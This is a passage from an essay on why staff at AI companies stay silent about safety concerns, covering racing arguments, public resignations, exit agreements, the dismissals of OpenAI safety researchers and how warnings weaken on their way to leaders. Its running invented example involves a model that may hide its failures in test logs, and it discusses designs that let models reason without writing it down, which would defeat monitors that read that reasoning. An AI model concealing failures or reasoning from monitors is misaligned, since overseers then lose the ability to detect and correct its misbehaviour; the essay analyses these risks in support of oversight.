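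The harder question is how rivals would respond to a slowdown. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 12% if a company races and leads, 15% if it slows down and a worse rival takes over, and 6% if it slows down and its rivals do too. Racing is then safer only if the chance that rivals would keep racing is more than two in three. Staff can rarely estimate that chance well, and their own company's behaviour affects it, because rivals are asking the same question. If five companies each assume the others will race, that assumption alone can lead them all to race.

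The argument can be sound, and a careful person could accept it. It is strongest when a less careful rival is close behind, no agreement is realistic, and the company actually uses its lead to work on safety. Anthropic relied on a version of the argument when it dropped its commitment to pause.

The trouble starts when staff apply an argument about the whole company to each individual concern. The tester in the invented example wants a two-week delay. Her manager replies that a delay would help a competitor with weaker safeguards, so going ahead with the release is the responsible choice. If that competitor is two months behind, the manager is wrong, because the company would still be ahead after the delay. But the argument is hard to answer in a meeting because it makes the tester look careless about the risk she raised. After hearing it a few times, she may repeat it to herself and never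 write the memo.

Ashforth and Anand list "others are worse than we are" among the standard rationalisations for misconduct. Here the argument is also self-defeating, because a company stays more careful than its rivals only if concerns like the tester's change what it does. Staff who withhold each concern to protect the company's lead gradually remove the reason for wanting it to lead. One way to test the argument is to ask the manager making it what finding would justify a delay. A manager who can name one is weighing the competition against the danger, but if no finding would ever be enough, the competition is just an excuse.

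### Selective hiring and a splintered culture

An outsider opened an online discussion of how responsible employees might make up an irresponsible company. The outsider observed that bankruptcy is as bad as the end of the world for a company that cares only about money. Such a company might take a risk that every one of its employees would refuse to take. It could hire people who do not worry or are too shy to speak up, keep knowledge of the risks inside one isolated team, or rely on each dissenter expecting to be replaced after refusing alone. The outsider offered these as possibilities and stressed that nobody has to plan them.

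An OpenAI researcher who replied thought that selective hiring was very real but mostly self-selection. The researcher said that many people who fear AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those inside who care a lot about this often leave, in large part because of the stress. Most of those who left, the researcher said, had felt sidelined or unhappy. The researcher knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably dismissed for acting on such beliefs, and called the circumstances complicated.

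The same researcher doubted that OpenAI had a single culture. Its staff had roughly doubled every year, and recruits from Google and Amazon had formed small groups that kept their old employers' habits. Most people had no strong beliefs about where AI was going because they saw their work as just a job, so no taboo was needed to stop them arguing about it. Van Maanen and Schein would expect something like this at a company where so many newcomers have no experienced member to learn from.

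This is only one employee's impression, but it is some evidence against the idea that everyone absorbs the core group's beliefs. A small inner circle could still make the decisions while thousands of others pay little attention to its philosophy. The tester's manager might then cut the warning out of habit rather than loyalty, after ten years at a company where gaps in a log were always harmless.

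Another participant objected that it makes little difference whether OpenAI intends the result. If worried people do not apply, and worried staff feel sidelined and leave, the company has filtered them out. A later survey that found staff calm about the risks would then reflect who had stayed more than how serious the risks were.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Anthropic's staff, by contrast, seem to talk about catastrophe constantly. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the company on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote in posts on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

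Coxon wrote that many OpenAI staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, according to the summary of his thread in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. This fits the OpenAI researcher's description of colleagues who see their work as just a job. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic did understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). This is the argument that rivals are worse, and Coxon was leaving because he no longer accepted it.

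Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners in future. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. This is direct testimony that fear of rivals affects how people at Anthropic reason, though it comes from a recent hire, who may have noticed the fear because he had not been there long enough to share it.

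"It's what we've all been saying," one of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public, and that this was a good thing. The New York Times story that quoted these messages, which the Irish Times also carried, described similar conversations at OpenAI, Meta and Google, based on interviews with a dozen employees.

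The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) offers an explanation for why hardly any of these people had said in public what so many of them believed. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will join in. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and each new rioter brings in the next until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, even though the crowd's views would be almost exactly the same.

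The model can also describe employees deciding whether to say publicly that their company is moving too fast. It explains how a widespread worry can stay private and why it matters who leaves. If the three people with thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 feel sidelined and quietly take other jobs, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 51, but none of the remaining 97 will speak first. Someone who resigns publicly, as Coxon did, can still prompt the others to speak.

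Several colleagues followed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also posted warnings that week.

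Granovetter's model fits these events only loosely, however. Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). In July, Amodei and several other leading figures had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society might need the option of buying time to deal with the risks, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The Hugging Face attack had also alarmed staff at several companies that month. Coxon was the loudest early voice but not the first, and the attack may have lowered everyone's threshold at once. Nobody measured the thresholds, and one can always invent a set that fits what happened.

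It is also unclear how many people "we all" covers. News reports named only a handful of current employees who agreed in public, out of thousands at these companies, and people in a group chat about AI risk are likely to be worried about it. A cascade can favour management too, as when most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 demanding Altman's return.

Still, the messages show that staff had raised the concern only with each other, in a group chat where they could not delay a release. After Coxon resigned, workers at several companies urged their top executives to pause development, The Irish Times reported. Fear of reprisal may have kept some of them from doing so earlier. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, attributed their hesitation to a fear of seeming too alarmist or extreme.

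### Anthropic's response

Anthropic told CBS News that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo. Amodei went further, saying on CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports. He said that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible company and had been criticising the pace of the whole industry. This is a generous reading of a thread that accused both companies by name of acting irresponsibly, although Coxon could still have considered Anthropic the most responsible company.

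By then Amodei had published his call for the industry to slow down. He told CNN that if "we" went too slowly, the wrong people would be in charge of the technology, which would also make disaster much more likely. Amodei accepted most of Coxon's diagnosis but kept the argument Coxon had rejected. Paddo points out that their remedies were far apart, since Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei's plan did not involve halting training.

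At least one Anthropic director, Amodei, knew about the danger, took it seriously, and had said so before Coxon resigned. Ignorance among the company's leaders therefore does not explain why the concern didn't have more effect.

### The case for a shared safety culture

Many people at Anthropic would say this shows a healthy culture. Hubinger could say publicly that his employer had no plan for its central problem, and the chief executive broadly agreed with a man who had just denounced the company. Shared beliefs also make a warning quicker to understand. If everyone between the tester and the board already worries that models may hide their failures, three logging gaps after three failed tasks need little explanation, and "minor logging gaps" would seem a strange summary.

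Research on organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents supports this. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld (1999) describe a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship sent all its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony. A carrier's culture is about as strong as any, and it got an embarrassing report to the top in minutes. However, researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so these cases have the same weakness as the disaster cases.

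A shared culture can speed up concerns about how to do the work while making it harder to question the work itself. The seaman raised the first kind of concern and did not ask whether the ship should be at sea. The tester's concern about log gaps is also of the first kind, and would probably be heard at a company full of people who worry about AI. Coxon, however, objected to the race, and colleagues who agreed with him about the danger could keep working because they also agreed with each other about the rivals.

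Shared beliefs can also overstate the danger. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks the extinction percentages that insiders quote, describing them as the product of a very strange niche community, with no real method behind them. If researchers pick up their estimates from one another, fifty people who say 10% may provide little more evidence than one. A director who hears such a figure would learn more by asking how each person reached it and which test results would change it.

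## Why staff stay silent, and what happened to some who spoke

A tester may recognise a danger, doubt that competition excuses it, and still never write a memo about it. Employee silence means withholding a concern from people who could act on it. A tester who asks her manager about gaps in a test log and accepts the answer is not silent in this sense.

Most silence comes from fear, loyalty or a sense of futility. A frightened employee expects to be punished for speaking, perhaps by losing a promotion or a job. A loyal employee may keep quiet to protect a colleague, a team or the company's reputation. Someone else may believe that speaking would change nothing. Linn Van Dyne, Soon Ang and Isabel Botero (2003) drew a similar distinction and warned that managers easily misread silence, because it looks much the same whatever the motive.

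A manager who misreads why an employee stays silent will probably choose the wrong remedy. An anonymous form may help someone who is afraid, but not someone who thinks nobody reads the forms, and a loyal employee may see using one as a betrayal. The motives also combine. A tester may accept some risk to her career if she thinks her memo has an even chance of delaying the release, but if she thinks the chance is one in fifty, the prospect of an awkward conversation is enough to stop her.

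### Leaving, speaking up and staying loyal

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyal people put off leaving, and may argue harder for change because they expect to live with the result. Loyalty can therefore lead to objections as well as silence. Someone loyal to an AI company's stated purpose may speak up where someone loyal to its chief executive would not.

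An organization may hear fewer complaints when people can easily leave. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly even as lorries took its business. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway no longer heard from the people most likely to complain. AI researchers also have excellent job alternatives, which gives weight to their threats to leave but means a company may lose its most persistent critics first.

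OpenAI's departures in 2024 fit this pattern. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left, two of whom were fired. Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Leopold Aschenbrenner apparently did not sign the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which 95% of staff signed. By late May 2024, none of them still worked there. Others who didn't sign may have stayed, so this doesn't show that anyone lost a job for refusing to sign. But OpenAI had lost several people willing to disagree with nearly all their colleagues.

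Some people explain publicly why they are leaving. Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of superhuman AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published an essay against advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter. A public resignation can reach directors who never heard the concern internally, but its author can no longer see test results for the company's next model. The person's team may also be dissolved. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he and its other leader left, and that its AGI Readiness team ended when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned.

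Hirschman thought that staying was also risky. He drew on James Thomson's account of Lyndon Johnson's White House, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War became recognised dissenters. Their colleagues listened politely, felt better for having heard the other side, and discounted arguments they had expected. Colleagues may come to discount a safety researcher who objects to every release in the same way.

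### How a whole organisation becomes silent

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) argued that widespread silence comes from the organisation rather than from timid individuals. In their account, some managers dislike negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. These managers tend to centralise decisions, create few channels for criticism and react badly to the criticism they receive. Employees then compare experiences and come to believe that speaking up is both pointless and dangerous. Morrison and Milliken called this shared belief a climate of silence.

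Morrison and Milliken's theory explains why a new tester may keep quiet without having seen a manager punish anyone. She has heard what happened to the last person who complained, possibly from someone who was not there either. The theory also suggests that replacing one bad manager won't quickly change what people expect. But Morrison and Milliken did not test the theory in the paper that proposed it, and a company where people keep quiet about problems is hard to tell apart from one where they have little to complain about.

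Employees who heard about one reported exchange at OpenAI could easily have become more convinced that speaking up was futile. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman in which twenty House Democrats recounted this exchange, citing The New York Times.

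### Evidence from other workplaces

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they have nothing to fear. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) arranged for students to hear that another participant, "Glen Lester", should phone home about some very good or very bad news. When Lester arrived, students with bad news were more likely than those with good news to pass on only the request to phone, without saying what kind of news it was. The students had not caused the news, and Lester had no power over them.

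Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987) tested whether people's reluctance to deliver bad news comes from private discomfort or from concern about how they appear. They had students tell a test-taker whether he had passed or failed. Students he could see took about twice as long to report a failure as a success, while students he could not see showed no such delay. This modestly supports anonymous reporting, though telling a stranger his test result is very different from telling a chief executive that a release is unsafe.

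Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance, and 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason, which about 30% gave, was fear of a label such as "troublemaker". A quarter mentioned futility and slightly fewer mentioned retaliation. Some also worried about getting a colleague into trouble. The sample was small, and recalling one such occasion does not mean that someone usually stays silent. Still, the interviews suggest that a rule against retaliation would leave much of the problem unsolved, because it could not stop colleagues from thinking less of someone who speaks up.

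James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) found that people also follow unspoken rules about speaking up, such as never going over the boss's head and never raising a problem without solid data. The second rule is especially hard to meet in AI safety. The tester's three log gaps in 400 runs are not solid data, and collecting more would require the two-week delay the tester wants to ask for.

Edmondson's better-known work concerns psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a naive question. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from errors, and that teams that did so tended to perform better. The study covered only one company, and it measured associations, so good performance may also have made people feel safe.

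Edmondson's earlier study of eight hospital units (1996) found that units with better leadership seemed to make more medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to report errors. If a board sees safety reports double after a change of management, staff might likewise have become more willing to report problems.

Employees who speak up can also understate their concerns. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, examined interviews at a consulting firm where employees first rated their workplace and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably and later voiced a substantive concern about it. Employees also softened what they said and avoided assigning blame. A tester who writes that the log gaps are "probably nothing, but worth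 a look" may be privately alarmed.

### What surveys of AI workers can tell us

In October 2026, Movchan Agency reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% the loss of equity. But the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who didn't challenge an exaggerated sales claim would count. "AI workers" is also a far broader group than staff at frontier companies. The 82% figure suggests that this kind of silence is common in the industry, but it doesn't show how often a tester at OpenAI or Google DeepMind keeps quiet about a serious risk.

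Evidence from inside frontier companies is more relevant but comes from only a few people. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns, reported in 2025 that many of the employees it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection, so it is likely to hear from people who want it.

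AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions that only people who work at these companies should be able to answer. AIWI promises a report but says it will not compare companies. Worried staff may be more willing to take part, although the most frightened may not trust any survey.

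### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could keep their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, only if they signed a promise not to disparage the company, according to The Information. Vox, which exposed the practice, reported that the agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. According to a forum post cited in AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, the agreement had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

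Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign. He risked losing about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. After the Vox story, Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from their promises, unless the promises were mutual.

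Even if OpenAI never used the power, the agreements' threat to 85% of a family's wealth gave a former employee a financial reason to stay quiet. That person could otherwise have been unusually useful to a director, because they knew the company well and no longer needed a manager's approval.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called Right to Warn. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns have failed. The last request is the most contentious because it would let employees judge when those other ways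 had failed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how few details the whistleblowers offered. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, as some employees believed. Microsoft denied this, but later told The New York Times that Bing had run a small trial without prior approval from the safety board Microsoft shared with OpenAI. Platformer also acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Outsiders can't tell whether the whistleblowers had little to reveal or weren't allowed to reveal more.

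Current staff still faced some pressure after the exit agreements ended. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that summer that people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was appropriate. He had already left the company and had his own dispute with it. If he was right, researchers could lose the habit of writing down their worries long before anyone threatened them.

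### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team as Leike, wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he first shared the memo with colleagues and some leaders, then sent it to a couple of directors after a serious security incident a few weeks later. By his account, the directors pressed management about security, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

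OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three outside researchers for comment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* briefly reports the same defence. Aschenbrenner also said someone at OpenAI had told him explicitly that he was being fired, rather than warned again, because of the memo to the directors.

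OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his dismissal. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Both sides could be right about the document. Aschenbrenner may have broken a rule by sharing it, and OpenAI may have punished him more severely because he had embarrassed executives in front of directors. The key question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who shared the same document but never wrote to the board. No outsider can answer that, and only Aschenbrenner's side has described the conversation in which he heard the reason for his dismissal.

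His concern got most of the way along the route. He noticed a problem and voiced it, and directors received it in writing and questioned management. Staff who believe his version will have learned that a memo can reach the board and change what directors ask, but that its author may have left the company by the time management answers.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all criticised the AI industry openly while working on safety at OpenAI. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The blogger thezvi collected this post and similar ones by the other two in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

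During the summer of 2026, Balesni and Korbak worried that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Safety staff read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and such designs would make this much harder. Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build such models. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive; the Journal's account appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

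On 1 September, The Information published a story about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said that investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. The security team found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

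Each gave a different account of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without examples, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had once given her for recruiting. She had asked IT to remove the access, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and told the executive within minutes.

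OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A company spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. In a public note on 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said there had been a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter, but did not describe it. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the text of the note.

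In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues recommended that the company keep its promise to give outside safety auditors a place inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers under clear rules. OpenAI's leaders replied that they "strongly" agreed. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but by mid-November it had announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

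That agreement does not show why OpenAI dismissed them. A company can share an employee's aims but object to the employee's methods. It can also endorse a popular recommendation because doing so would end an embarrassing dispute.

They also wrote that colleagues were hearing rumours about "a shared board-level memo", and that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. They called the allegation a mistaken assumption but did not say what the memo contained or who had allegedly shared it. Even if the rumour is false, staff who connect the dismissals with a memo for the board may decide that any contact with directors is risky.

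### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

A tester at OpenAI might be 70% confident that the company dismissed the three for good reasons, and see a 30% chance that it punished them for their views. If she thinks a company willing to punish people for their views would have a one in ten chance of dismissing her for writing a memo, she would estimate a 3% risk of losing her job over something that may achieve nothing. Many people would keep quiet at those odds, even while believing that their employer was probably right.

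Vague rules make this worse because people who are unsure what is forbidden also avoid some of what is allowed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that staff now had to guess what was allowed. OpenAI called the policies clear. Even if they were, colleagues who don't know what the three did can't tell which conduct to avoid, and may give up permitted conversations too.

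An employer has some good reasons not to explain a dismissal. Details could expose the secret it wants to protect, invite a lawsuit or humiliate the people it has dismissed. Thezvi suggests that the Aschenbrenner case may have taught OpenAI to say less, because the explicit reason reported in that case made the company look worse. He argues that OpenAI can now restore trust only through actions that require a real sacrifice, such as visibly treating its fierce internal critics well, since any company would say that it welcomes debate.

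Strict enforcement of confidentiality can also protect safety work. If executives believe that safety staff leak, they will stop showing them the designs of new models, and the staff won't be able to spot dangers in those designs. Anthropic gives METR broad access to its systems but tells staff not to share model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. If a company ignored real breaches, its safety researchers might speak freely but know little about its newest models.

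The direct evidence that staff are afraid to speak up comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties, and Wang worried that staff would not tell auditors what was going on. Korbak and Wang are well placed to know, but they are also parties to the dispute.

Staff kept talking to reporters. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that leaders would put profit first, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

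Fear may affect where staff raise concerns as well as whether they raise them. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and large technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. One case involved OpenAI's security team, which had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to identify employees with access to leaked information. A director who learns of a danger from a newspaper cannot easily ask the anonymous source which test to look at.

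### Telling a pretext from enforcement

OpenAI might have dismissed the three for their views and given a pretext, or it might have dismissed them for breaking confidentiality rules that it would have enforced against anyone. Balesni has considered a less sinister explanation than a pretext, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In that case, OpenAI would have believed its stated reason but still treated them unfairly.

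The timing is consistent with both sides' accounts. OpenAI was looking for the source of a real leak, so it had a reason to examine people's contacts regardless of their opinions. But the leak concerned designs that the researchers had been arguing against, so the people with the most to say about the subject were also natural suspects. Their public criticism alone is weak evidence of a pretext, because hundreds of OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* and there is no sign that the company dismissed them in large numbers.

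The comparison with colleagues that Becker's labelling theory suggests would be much more informative. Suppose ten employees had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, four were outspoken about safety, and OpenAI dismissed three, all from those four. If it had picked the three at random from the ten, the chance that all of them would be outspoken is 1 in 30. That would be strong evidence of a pretext unless the outspoken four had also shared more sensitive material, which is quite possible, since people who campaign for outside scrutiny talk to more outsiders. The security team questioned others besides the three, so OpenAI knows what those people had done and whether they kept their jobs.

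A written ban on Signal would favour OpenAI if it dated from before the summer and the company had enforced it against a sales manager, but not if the company wrote or first applied it in September. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If executives used them too, using them would be a poor reason to dismiss the researchers, though what the researchers wrote in them could still be a good one.

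The reasons given for a dismissal should also stay the same over time. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a pattern of misconduct and did not link them to communication with METR. Korbak says he was told that communication with METR was the reason. Either OpenAI gave him a different reason in private, or one of the two accounts is incomplete. A written explanation from the day of the meeting would have settled this, but the three say they never received one.

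The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, why this was a fireable offence, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The Safety and Security Committee could find out the answers without publishing anyone's messages by having an outside lawyer read the investigation file, compare the three with the colleagues the security team also questioned, and tell staff whether OpenAI had applied the same rules to everyone.

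## How leaders become cut off from bad news

Leadership insulation means that leaders seldom hear bad news or disagreement directly, whether or not anyone intends this. When a tester reports a concern to her manager, the managers above her will shorten it, reword it and decide whether their bosses need to see it. As a result, a chief executive can go months without hearing much bad news first-hand.

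Structural secrecy, which Barkett and colleagues looked for at AI companies, is one of the main reasons leaders become cut off from bad news. When an organisation divides work between teams, ranks people in a hierarchy and lets each team develop its own specialised language, information tends to stay with the team that produced it, even though nobody has hidden it. The causes can also be more personal, such as a chief executive with a bad temper or a manager who wants a promotion.

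In the invented example, the tester suspected that a model was hiding its failures, and the directors saw "Logging reliability 99.25%". If the chief executive also saw only that figure, he was insulated. If he read the tester's memo and ordered the vaguer wording so that directors would not ask questions, he concealed the danger from them. If he read the memo, understood it and approved the release because he thought the risk was small, he rejected the warning. The release goes ahead in all three cases, so outsiders cannot tell from the outcome which one happened.

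Better reporting would help an insulated chief executive, who might have delayed the release if he had seen the memo. If a chief executive has read the memo and disagrees with it, only someone with the power to overrule him could change the result.

Leaders sometimes cut themselves off from bad news because they prefer not to know. The managers Jackall interviewed for *Moral Mazes* described bosses who took credit for their subordinates' work but left the details to them, partly because knowing about a problem could make the bosses responsible for it. A chief executive who asks staff to bring him only solutions will hear about fewer problems, even if he never tells anyone to hide anything.

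### How a warning weakens on the way up

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on conclusions without the evidence behind them. Suppose a tester thinks there is a one in four chance that a model hid its failures and a three in four chance that the logging software is faulty. Her manager writes "probably a software fault". The next manager, who has never seen the logs, writes "software fault". Both managers passed on the most likely explanation, but the one in four chance of a deceptive model is now missing from the report, and the executive who reads it has no reason to ask whether the model hid its failures.

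Specialised language can hide a connection between two reports. A security engineer might report unusual network traffic from a test, while an alignment researcher reports that a model strayed from its task. Both may be describing the same event, but an executive who knows neither field well could easily treat them as two small problems.

Compartmentalised projects make it even harder to connect related events. AI companies restrict access to unreleased models and their designs because they have good reason to fear leaks and theft. But if three teams each see one odd event and none is allowed to see the others' work, each can reasonably treat its own event as a fluke.

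Delegation also limits what chief executives hear. They cannot make every security decision, so they delegate the job and hear mainly about problems that the person responsible could not solve or chose to mention. This works well if that person is free to say that a release should wait, but if they must also deliver the release on time, every warning goes first to someone for whom a delay would be a failure.

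Subordinates who want promotion have their own reasons to withhold information from their bosses. For *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read studied 52 pairs of managers, each a superior and a subordinate, at three large companies. He asked both managers in each pair how difficult various problems in the subordinate's job were, and took their agreement as a sign of how accurately the subordinate had kept the boss informed. The more a subordinate wanted to move up, the less the two agreed. This pattern was weaker among subordinates who trusted their bosses.

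Read's measure is indirect, because a boss and a subordinate may also disagree when the boss doesn't listen. A survey taken at one time also can't show that ambition caused the disagreement. But the result fits what managers told Jackall two decades later about giving bosses the news they wanted.

### Experiments on filtering and power

Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts tested filtering more directly in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974). Participants played members of an organisation and decided which information to send to a superior, a subordinate or a colleague of equal rank. The researchers varied the direction of the message and how much the sender trusted the receiver. People tended to send favourable information upwards and hold back unfavourable information, and they filtered more when they distrusted the receiver.

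The participants had no real careers to protect, so the experiments cannot show how much managers filter information at work, but they do show that people start filtering as soon as they have a boss. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) reviews field studies from the same period, which likewise suggested that employees were particularly reluctant to give superiors negative information.

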